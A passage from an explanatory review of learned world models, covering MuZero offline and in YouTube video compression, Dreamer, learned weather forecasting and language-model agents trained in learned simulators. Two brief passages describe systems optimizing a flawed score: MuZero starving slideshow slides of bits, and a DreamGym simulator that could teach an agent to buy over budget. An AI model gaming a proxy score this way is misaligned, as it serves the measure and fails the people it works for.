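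EfficientZero V2, by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), brought the median to about 129% and the mean to about 243%. Both figures are averages over games in which points come fairly often, unlike *Montezuma's Revenge*. EfficientZero V2 also handles continuous actions by sampling them.

### Learning from fixed records

In medicine or industry, trying out actions can be dangerous or expensive, but records of past decisions may be plentiful. Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues (2021), in *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model*, adapted MuZero to this case by extending Reanalyze, which repeats searches on stored games. They varied the share of training targets that came from stored games but kept the total computation the same. When that share was 99.5%, the program needed 20 million frames per Atari game and reached a median of 127% of the human score. With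 200 million frames it reached 1,006%, and with 2 billion, 1,332%.

At 100%, the program never plays during training. Schrittwieser and colleagues call this version MuZero Unplugged. They trained it on records of the model-free program DQN playing 46 Atari games, with 200 million frames per game. In the next table, 100% is the score of the DQN program that produced the records.

| How the program trained | How it chose actions | Median score |
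|---|---|---|
| Copying the recorded actions | Policy alone | 54% |
| Copying the recorded actions | Search | 170% |
| Imitating new searches on the records | Policy alone | 203% |
| Imitating new searches on the records | Search | 265% |

The best competing method reached 156%. MuZero Unplugged matched or beat the recorded player in 44 of the 46 games, so it learned to do more than imitate. As in Hamrick and colleagues' experiments, much of the benefit of search remained when the trained program played without searching.

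Smaller sets of records gave uneven results. With 1% of the data, MuZero Unplugged scored 27,221 in *Asterix*, compared with 592 for the best of three rival methods. But in *Pong*, where the worst possible score is −21, it scored −16, while one rival method scored 19. With 10% of the data, its *Pong* score rose to 16.

A program that learns only from fixed records also can't correct its model through real play, as MuZero does. If the model overrates an action that the recorded player never took, the program can't try the action and find out. *Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model* (2022) lists limited data coverage and chance events among the conditions in which MuZero Unplugged may do badly. It proposes using the model to look only one step ahead, without a tree search. This method scored 43% higher than MuZero Unplugged on the Atari benchmark and reached the same level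 of performance in one hour instead of 17.8. A deep search may not be worth the extra computation when the model can't be checked against reality.

### Video compression at YouTube

The best-documented practical use of MuZero is in video compression. Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues trained MuZero to control libvpx, an open-source encoder for VP9, a video format that YouTube uses widely (*MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, 2022).

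For each frame, the encoder needs a whole number from 0 to 255 called the quantisation parameter. A lower number gives a better picture but uses more bits. The aim is the best quality for the whole video without exceeding a target bitrate. The choices depend on one another, because bits used on a quiet opening are unavailable for a busy ending, and because the encoder builds some frames from others. Engineers had set the parameter with handwritten rules.

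MuZero makes one decision per frame, based on the encoder's statistics from a first pass over the video, the quality and size of the frames encoded so far, the type of the next frame, and the target bitrate. In training, it ran 200 simulations with its learned model before each decision, and the real encoder then compressed the frame.

The encoder could in principle have served as the simulator inside the search, but training already involved 400 million encoded frames and occupied 3,000 processor cores. With 200 simulations per frame, encoding another frame for each simulation would have added about 80 billion.

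A video has no winner, so Mandhane and colleagues had to construct a score. They first tried a common approach, which subtracts a penalty from the quality when the video exceeds its target. No single penalty suits every video, and the resulting program needed more than three times as many bits as libvpx for the same quality. They replaced this with "self-competition", in which the program tries to beat its own earlier attempts at the same video and target:

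- If the new attempt and the running average of earlier ones both stay within the target, the program wins (+1) when the new quality is higher than the average and loses (−1) when it is lower.
- If either exceeds the target, the program wins when the new attempt exceeds it by no more than the average did, and loses otherwise.

Suppose earlier attempts averaged 38.0 decibels of quality within the target, and a new one reaches 38.4. The program wins, and the average moves to 0.1 × 38.0 + 0.9 × 38.4 = 38.36. An attempt at 38.2, which would have won before, now loses. The standard rises as the program improves, much as a self-play opponent does.

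This needs repeated attempts at every combination of video and target. The training set had 20,000 short videos and five targets, which make 100,000 combinations. If a typical video has 150 frames, 400 million frames allow about 27 attempts at each combination.

Mandhane and colleagues also had the network predict the size and quality of both the last frame and the whole video. They found these extra predictions crucial for learning how the encoder behaves. The final win or loss apparently gave the model too little information by itself, although it had been enough in Go.

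The result was tested on 3,062 five-second YouTube clips at nine target bitrates. PSNR, the quality measure used in training, is based on the average error per pixel, while VMAF is designed to be closer to what viewers notice. The adjusted reward also gave credit for using fewer bits.

| Controller | Bits saved at equal PSNR | Bits saved at equal VMAF | Encodings over target | Over by more than 5% |
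|---|---|---|---|---|
| libvpx | – | – | 64.00% | 6.13% |
| MuZero | 4.72% | 0.53% | 20.34% | 2.04% |
| MuZero, adjusted reward | 6.28% | 1.88% | 16.10% | 2.25% |

MuZero used fewer bits than libvpx and met its targets more often. In one clip with a scene change near the end, libvpx ran short of bits, while MuZero had kept some in reserve. But the saving was much smaller when quality was measured by VMAF, so most of the gain was specific to the measure MuZero had trained on.

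Rate control has to be fast, so the tested program ran no search and chose the setting to which the policy gave the highest probability. The learned simulator was used only in training. The real encoder still compressed each frame and returned its size and quality.

DeepMind's *MuZero's first step from research into the real world* (2022) reports an average saving of 4% after launch on "a portion" of YouTube's live traffic. In Kahn's *YouTube video streaming now using A.I. that mastered chess and Go* (2022), however, Zhernov says the system was active on most of YouTube's videos. An undated DeepMind page, *AlphaZero and MuZero*, says MuZero still helps compress YouTube videos but gives no newer figure. These accounts all come from DeepMind or its staff, and no outside group has confirmed the saving.

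Kahn also describes a failure with slideshow videos. MuZero often spent its bits on the transitions, where the picture changes most, and too few on the slides that people want to look at. Chenjie Gu, one of the researchers, explained that MuZero doesn't understand how people experience video. The score it was optimizing didn't reflect what viewers cared about, so YouTube's engineers fixed the problem with hard-coded rules for such videos.

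### Practising inside a learned model

Danijar Hafner led the development of Dreamer, a series of programs that relies more heavily on a learned simulator. Each program trains a world model on recorded experience, then trains a policy entirely on sequences that the model generates. The finished policy acts without searching. Unlike MuZero's model, the models in the main Dreamer programs learn to reproduce the screen as well as rewards, which gives them much more to learn from when rewards are rare.

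In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues used DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks with the same settings. It was the first program to find diamonds in *Minecraft* without human examples. Finding them takes a long chain of steps, such as making tools. The policy was trained inside the learned model, but training that model took 100 million steps in the real game, or about 58 days of play.

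In *DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022), a real four-legged robot that started on its back learned to roll over, stand and walk in about an hour, without a separate simulator. When the researchers then pushed it, it learned within ten minutes to withstand the push or get back up quickly. Two robot arms learned from camera images to pick up and place objects. In all these cases, the robot kept collecting new experience, so the model's mistakes soon showed up as falls or missed objects.

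Dreamer 4 had no such correction. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded human *Minecraft* play and didn't run it in the game until the final test. Its policy first learned to imitate the players, then improved through training inside the world model.

In the real game, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of attempts and an iron pickaxe in 29%, but it found a diamond in only 0.7%. It was still the first agent to find diamonds by learning from recorded play alone, a task that can take more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Its model learned much of how actions change the picture even when only 100 hours of the video came with the players' actions.

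### Weather forecasting

Weather models predict a physical system without doing any planning. Conventional models divide the atmosphere into a grid and solve equations for air flow, heat and moisture, which requires a supercomputer. A learned model replaces those calculations with a network that predicts the next state of the atmosphere from the most recent ones.

The training data are unusually good because ERA5, a reanalysis from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), provides a complete global state for every hour over several decades. A reanalysis reconstructs past weather by combining historical observations with a physics model.

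*Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) describes GraphCast, a network trained on 39 years of this data. GraphCast takes two weather states six hours apart and predicts the state six hours after the second. It then uses its own prediction as input, and 40 such steps give a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip. GraphCast was more accurate than ECMWF's main physics forecast on 90% of 1,380 test measures, each a combination of a variable, an altitude and a lead time.

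GraphCast gives a single forecast, and training it to minimize average squared error makes that forecast too smooth. If a storm might pass to the north or to the south, the prediction with the lowest expected error is a weak storm spread across both paths. Its successor, GenCast, generates many possible forecasts instead, for much the same reason that Stochastic MuZero draws chance outcomes. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) reports that GenCast did better than ECMWF's physics-based set of forecasts on 97.2% of 1,320 measures.

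Weather agencies have since put learned models into daily use. ECMWF began running its own, AIFS, in February 2025 and added an ensemble version, which produces many forecasts for the same period, in July. According to *ECMWF's AI forecasts become operational* (2025), AIFS outperforms physics models by up to 20% on many measures. ECMWF runs AIFS alongside its physics model, which has a much finer grid.

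The US weather agency, NOAA, followed in December 2025 (*NOAA deploys new generation of AI-driven global weather models*). Its main learned model, based on GraphCast, uses 0.3% of the computing power of the physics model. It predicts the paths of tropical storms better than the physics model at longer range, but predicts their strength less well. NOAA also combines 31 learned forecasts with 31 physics-based ones, and reports that the mixture beats either group alone on most measures. This is probably because the two methods make different mistakes, as with AlphaGo's mixture of value network and rollouts.

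The physics models also supply the learned ones with data. They helped produce ERA5, and they help produce the starting point for each new forecast by filling in the parts of the atmosphere that no instrument has measured. *End-to-end data-driven weather prediction* (Allen, Markou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that forecasts directly from observations, without a starting point from a physics model, but its training still relied on ERA5.

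### Conditions for success

The successful systems had a large supply of true outcomes from outside the model. For rate control, the encoder reported the real size and quality of every frame. For weather, each forecast can be checked against the actual weather within days. The amount of data needed ranges from an hour for a walking robot to decades for global weather, depending on how much of the relevant behaviour each hour contains. Dreamer 4 had thousands of hours of *Minecraft* play, but players spend little of that time mining diamonds.

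Training requires a correct score as well as plenty of outcomes. Forecasters can compare a predicted temperature with a measured one, and a backgammon game has a winner, but video quality has no equally clear definition. MuZero improved on the measure it was trained on, but slideshows showed that this measure differed from what viewers wanted.

Learned models are also least reliable in situations unlike their training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* by removing all category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones from a weather network's training data. The network then badly underestimated category 5 storms. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean region, the network could still forecast them there, using what it had learned from strong storms in other regions.

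*Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness in leading AI models trained on their full data. ECMWF's physics model predicted record heat, cold and wind better than GraphCast and other networks, which tended to predict values closer to the old records. The physics model's equations for air flow still apply in a record storm, whereas a network has to extrapolate from weaker storms.

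Planning makes this problem harder. A forecaster's errors don't affect what weather comes next, but a search or a policy trained inside a model looks for actions with high predicted scores, including actions that score well only because the model is wrong. He and colleagues found that MuZero's policy limits this by keeping the search close to familiar play, but the same restriction makes it harder to discover a better plan. Unlike a system that learns only from records, one that can act in the real environment can test such a plan and learn from the result, as the robot did when the researchers pushed it.

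## Learned simulators in language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by writing text, such as a search query, a command or the name of a button to click. Another program carries out the action and returns the result as text, which the model reads before acting again. To plan ahead, the agent has to predict these results. Researchers disagree about whether a language model can learn to predict them well enough or will always need a separate planner or simulator.

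### The argument and the AlphaGo reply

The case for a separate component goes like this:

1. Good planning requires predicting what each action will do and checking whether the whole plan works.
2. Training on text doesn't give a language model a reliable way to do either.
3. A language-model agent therefore needs another component to do them.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher, make similar arguments but favour different components. LeCun wants a world model that a network learns mainly from video and other sensory data, along with a planner that uses it. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati and colleagues propose "LLM-Modulo" systems, in which a language model suggests plans and sound verifiers check them. A verifier is sound if it never approves a plan that fails under the formal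 description of the task.

The history of AlphaGo suggests a reply:

1. AlphaGo's search needed the coded rules of Go to work out each next position.
2. MuZero's search used a learned network instead, and MuZero played Go at least as well as AlphaZero.
3. So if a system depends on an external simulator today, its successors may not.

One example is enough to support this modest conclusion. The stronger conclusion that language-model agents will stop needing external simulators would also require their tasks to provide the kind of training that allowed MuZero to learn its model.

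The reply also leaves much of both positions unrefuted. MuZero has a dedicated dynamics model and a coded planner, which is close to what LeCun recommends. Its network never replaced a sound verifier, because coded rules still scored its training games. DeepMind also kept an exact checker for AlphaProof. The reply is strongest against the idea that people have to write an accurate simulator by hand.

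### Language models as simulators

A language model can learn a policy and a world model from the same records. Suppose a record alternates between states and actions: *s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁* and so on. The model predicts each part from everything before it, so the probability of everything after *s₀* is

*p(a₀ | s₀) · p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · p(a₁ | s₀, a₀, s₁) · …*

A language model's predictions of actions make up a policy, and its predictions of states make up a world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) therefore argues that next-word prediction can teach both without a separate network or training objective.

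Unlike MuZero's model, a language model trained this way must also predict irrelevant details. When trained on web pages, for example, it has to predict the advertisements as well as the price, and the loss gives no extra weight to the words that determine whether a plan works.

Early attempts used existing language models without further training. In 2023, Hao and colleagues had a language model propose steps and predict their results inside a tree search. In 2024, Wang, Todd and colleagues tested whether language models could simulate text games. Li, Wang and colleagues, who trained language models specifically as simulators, wrote in *From Word to World* (2025) that such methods often had limited accuracy.

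Researchers collected tens of thousands of sessions in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, worked on tasks in text environments. They fine-tuned two small models on these sessions to predict the environment's next response, including whether the task was complete. The table shows how often the prediction matched the real response exactly. The larger models in the second column were given only three examples.

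| Environment | Best larger model, three examples | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | Success kept in the real environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, household tasks | 77% | 99.9% | 96% |
| SciWorld, science experiments | 73% | 98.6% | 91% |
| TextWorld, text adventures | 49% | 70.6% | 92% |
| WebShop, online shopping | 66% | 79.1% | 67% |
| StableToolBench, calls to online tools | 0% | 48.9% | – |

The last column shows results for whole tasks. Seven agents worked entirely inside the learned simulator, and the researchers then repeated their actions in the real environment. In WebShop, those actions succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 30% when the agents worked in the real shop from the start, a ratio of 67%. TextWorld did well on this test despite its lower accuracy, partly because exact matching counts a correct response as wrong if the wording differs.

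The near-perfect scores in ALFWorld and SciWorld came from tests in which the simulator received a full description of the starting state, which can include things the agent can't see, such as the contents of a closed drawer. The simulator had to apply the environment's rules but didn't have to guess where everything was.

WebShop gave no such description, so the simulator had to invent search results. When Li and colleagues started the simulation with real search results, the proportion of success that carried over for GPT-4o rose from 56% to nearly 100%. The simulator had apparently learned how the shop responds to actions but lacked the shop's product data, which can't be inferred from how shops work in general. MuZero did not face this problem in Go, because both players can see the whole board.

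Like MuZero's models, the simulators also performed worse on unfamiliar behaviour. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker agent, often took actions that GPT-4o wouldn't have taken. In SciWorld, a simulator trained on 4,000 GPT-4o sessions preserved only 49% of GPT-4o-mini's success. One trained on 1,000 sessions from each of four agents, not including GPT-4o-mini, preserved 81%.

Li and colleagues also used a simulator to check purchases in WebShop, where buying a product ends the task and a mistake can't be undone. An agent could use the simulator to predict whether a purchase would succeed, and keep shopping if it predicted failure. With up to two checks per task, the average success rate of the seven agents rose from 30.2% to 34.7%. With up to 50, it was 33.7%. Li and colleagues suggest that repeated checks lead agents into situations where the simulator is less reliable. MuZero had similarly stopped benefiting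 from extra search in Atari.

### Training on program execution

Programming gives a language model something closer to the rules of Go, since an interpreter can run a program and return the exact result. Meta used such results to train Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model described in *CWM* (2025).

Part of the training data is execution traces. A trace lists each line of a program as it runs, along with the values of the local variables. If *x* is 3 and the next line is `y = x + 1`, the model has to predict that *y* becomes 4. *Debugging code world models* (2026) describes the line as the action and the variables as the state. Meta traced more than 120 million Python functions, as well as tests from real software projects.

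Meta also collected 3 million sessions in which a language-model agent tried to fix bugs or add missing code. These sessions contain the agent's commands and the computer's responses. Meta kept the failed attempts because they also show what commands do.

To measure the effect of each kind of data, the team trained smaller models with 8 billion parameters. It tested them on giving the output of a short function and on SWE-bench Verified, in which a model has to fix problems in real software.

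| Data added during training | Function outputs predicted | Software problems fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three kinds | 45.4% | 14.6% |
| Proposed code changes from GitHub | 44.6% | 18.6% |
| Code changes and execution traces | 73.9% | 18.4% |
| Code changes, traces and agent sessions | 74.5% | 22.1% |

Training on execution traces made the model much better at predicting what code does, but no better at fixing software. A model can therefore become a better simulator without becoming a better agent, at least when it simulates single lines of code and the task involves a whole project. Training on agent sessions did help with fixing software, but those sessions contain both an agent's actions and their results, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from predicting results and how much from imitating another agent.

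The full-sized model predicts the variables exactly at about 97% of steps on the function test. A trace averages 497 tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 20 steps. If errors were equally likely at every step, only 54% of traces (0.97^20) would have no errors. Yet the model gets the final output right 88% of the time, so either its errors are concentrated in a few traces or many of them don't affect the result.

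Reasoning in ordinary language was a better way for the model to predict an output than tracing every line. It got 94% right this way, using 1,164 tokens on average. In a harder test, models had to say whether a small program would ever stop. Trace training gave Meta's model no advantage there over Qwen3-32B, a general language model of the same size. Both scored about 94% with extended reasoning, and Qwen3-32B did better without it.

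During reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards, Meta scored the model's attempts by running code rather than relying on the model's predictions. An external service ran tens of thousands of code snippets per second to do this. The rules program had similarly scored MuZero's training games.

Running code in a real interpreter also helped the finished model a lot, even though it had been trained to simulate programs. It fixed 53.9% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified with one attempt at each. Choosing the most common answer from several attempts raised this to 58.4%. When Meta instead had the model write tests and ran them to select from 16 attempts, it reached 65.8%.

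### Training agents on real and predicted results

*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that learns from the results of its own actions without rewards. Training starts from recorded expert sessions. At each point in a session, the agent proposes several alternatives to the expert's action and tries them in the real environment. It might enter an invalid date on a flight-booking site and get an error message.

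Zhang and colleagues used these results in two ways. In "implicit world modeling", the network learns to predict the result of each action before it learns to imitate the expert. In "self-reflection", it compares the results of the expert's action and an alternative, writes an explanation of why the expert's choice was better, and trains on that explanation. The table gives success rates for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters:

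| Environment | Imitation only | With result prediction | With self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
| WebShop | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| TravelPlanner, planning trips | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
| Tau-Bench, tasks with several tools | 35.9% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
| WebArena-Lite, realistic websites | 4.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

Both methods beat imitation in all eight environments tested, for each of three models. In ALFWorld tasks outside the training conditions, result prediction raised the Llama model's success rate from 63.3% to 78.1%.

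The real results seem to matter, since the model's WebShop score fell to 25.0% when it trained on explanations written without seeing them. Zhang and colleagues also trained the model to prefer the expert's action over the alternatives, without predicting results. This scored 53.1%, compared with 58.6% with prediction, but the training soon became unstable, which makes the comparison less reliable.

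Learning to predict results improved the agent's policy, but the finished agent doesn't simulate anything before it acts. He and colleagues suggest that improving the policy may also be the main benefit of MuZero's model. So these gains show that the network can absorb knowledge about an environment, but they aren't evidence that the agent can plan with that knowledge.

*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces DreamGym, which trains a language model to stand in for the environment while an agent practises. Given the task, the history and the agent's latest action, the model generates written reasoning about what should happen, then outputs the next state and whether the agent has succeeded. It can also use similar examples from past sessions. The states omit irrelevant details, so a shopping page becomes a short list of products instead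 of the site's full code.

The same model generates new tasks from ones the agent sometimes completes and sometimes fails. Tasks with a success rate near 50% are the most useful, because attempts that all succeed or all fail give little information about which actions helped.

Chen and colleagues then tested the agents in the real environments. The table averages the success rates of three small agents, all trained with the same reinforcement-learning method:

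| Where the agent practised | Real steps in practice | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real environment | 80,000 | 64.4% | 72.0% | 6.5% |
| DreamGym only | 0 | 63.8% | 66.5% | 11.7% |
| DreamGym, then real environment | 5,000 | 72.5% | 74.4% | 11.6% |

Chen and colleagues describe the agents trained only in DreamGym as on a par with the others in WebShop and ALFWorld. That fits WebShop, but in ALFWorld they were 5.5 percentage points behind. In WebArena-Lite, DreamGym did better because practice in the real environment barely worked. The websites are slow to run and hard to reset, and the agents that practised there did about as well as agents that only imitated experts. (The paper's text mentions success rates above 30% in this environment, but the highest in its table is 14.5%.)

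The zero in the table refers only to the agent's own real practice. DreamGym's simulator, like Dreamer 4's world model, learned from recordings of real sessions. The best results in WebShop and ALFWorld came from adding a little real practice, which could correct habits that worked only in the simulator.

### Writing the rules as code

A language model can also write a simulator instead of acting as one. In experiments by Lehrach and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the simulator code, and a search using it usually matched or beat Gemini choosing moves itself.

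In the five games without hidden information, the simulator code written by the language model predicted new positions very accurately. Players that searched with this code did about as well as players that used the original game code, with 1,000 simulations per move on both sides.

Card games were harder because a player has to consider what the opponents might hold. The simulator needs an extra function to generate possible hidden cards consistent with what the player has seen. Gin rummy also has complicated scoring, and even after 500 calls to the language model, the code for it predicted only about 75% of new transitions correctly. The search still beat Gemini 2.5 Pro at the game, but mainly because Gemini played very badly and often forfeited.

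Lehrach and colleagues tested the code's predictions on games played at random, but *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* reports that code can pass this kind of test and still be inadequate for play. Suppose a special capture occurs in one random game out of 1,000. A test of five random games would have about a 0.5% chance of including it, so code that omits the rule would almost certainly pass, even though strong players might use the capture in every game.

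These results support part of Kambhampati's proposal. The language model could describe the game, but it played better when other programs applied the rules and searched. This brings back an external simulator like the one AlphaGo used. Because the agent can now write the simulator itself, there is one less reason to call needing one a permanent limitation.

This method only works for tasks whose rules can be written as a program. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) points out that code often fails to cover everything that can happen in an environment. For example, no one could write a short program that predicts how a customer will answer an email.

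### What Go supplied

MuZero had an unlimited supply of exact outcomes, a fixed set of actions and an undisputed score. A language-model agent may lack these advantages.

A program can play millions of games of Go, and a mistake in one doesn't affect the next. An agent on a real website may place an order or delete a file that it can't restore. Software tasks come closest to Go because a program can run in an isolated copy of a computer that researchers can reset. Meta built more than 35,000 such copies. For websites, DreamGym has reduced the need for real practice, but its simulator is limited by the quality of the recordings it learned from. Li and colleagues' results suggest that how much data is needed depends heavily on the environment. Accuracy in the household and science tasks levelled off at about 20,000 sessions, while predictions of online tools were still improving at 160,000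 examples.

An agent also has far more possible actions than a Go player, because it can write any text. Meta's model chooses from about 128,000 tokens at each step, so there are about 10^51 possible ten-token actions. Most are nonsense, but a language model is good at proposing a few sensible ones, much as Sampled MuZero searches only among actions drawn from its policy. In the early-experience study, trying a few alternatives at each step helped even in environments with open-ended actions, though success on realistic websites remained below 10%.

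DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried to train a reasoning model using a tree search inspired by AlphaGo and AlphaZero. Its January 2025 report on the model, DeepSeek-R1, lists the search among its unsuccessful attempts. The search divided answers into steps and used a value network to choose among them. There were far more possible continuations than in chess, and limiting the number at each step could trap the search among poor answers. The value network was also hard to train, so repeated rounds of search and training didn't keep improving the model. DeepSeek instead trained R1 by rewarding complete answers.

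The search failed because it lacked a reliable way to judge whether an unfinished answer was on the right track, not because it lacked a simulator. When a model reasons in text, the next state is simply the existing text plus the new step, so there is no need for a learned network to predict it. The result comes from one company's attempt with one method, and DeepSeek's report says that tree search can still help a finished model when it has a good value network.

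The score may be the hardest of the three to replace. Programs can check a finished game of Go, the answers to many mathematical problems and, less reliably, software. Many other tasks have no automatic check. Zhang and colleagues contrast AlphaGo's well-defined rewards with a website that appears to accept a form but doesn't indicate whether each entry was right. Their method learns from results without scoring them, but it still relies on experts to show which results are worth having.

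In DreamGym, the simulator determines whether the agent has succeeded. If it wrongly counts a purchase over the customer's budget as a success, the agent learns to make such purchases, and more practice strengthens the habit. In WebShop, tests in the real environment can reveal this error because the designers supplied a correct score. For a task such as writing a useful report, people may disagree about whether the agent succeeded, so it's less clear what a correct simulator should return.

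### How much the precedent shows

The AlphaGo case is a good reason not to assume that language-model agents will always need their current external tools, but it is a much weaker guide to which ones they will stop needing. In the evidence from 2025 and 2026, learned simulators worked best in game-like environments such as ALFWorld, where a small model learned to predict almost every response. They worked less well in online shopping, where the simulator lacked facts that training on general rules could not supply.

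Most of these experiments used agents with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so their low scores on realistic websites don't show what the largest current models can do. Larger models will probably make better predictions, and Zhang and colleagues found that their methods still helped a model with 70 billion parameters. But making a model larger won't give it the contents of a private database or settle what counts as a good report.

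Testing code can still be worthwhile even when a model predicts its behavior well, because a test takes little time and its result doesn't depend on the assumptions behind the code. Coding agents are therefore likely to keep using interpreters for the same reason that chess programs kept their coded rules. Learned simulators are more useful where a real trial is slow, expensive or impossible to undo, although training data is also hardest to collect in those cases.

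None of these studies includes a test like DeepMind's comparison of MuZero with AlphaZero at increasing amounts of search. Researchers could run a similar test with a language-model agent on a website they can copy and reset. One version of the agent would plan using its own predictions, and the other would try each plan on a copy of the site. If both performed equally well as search increased, including on sites absent from the training data, the AlphaGo precedent would be much stronger evidence about language-model agents.
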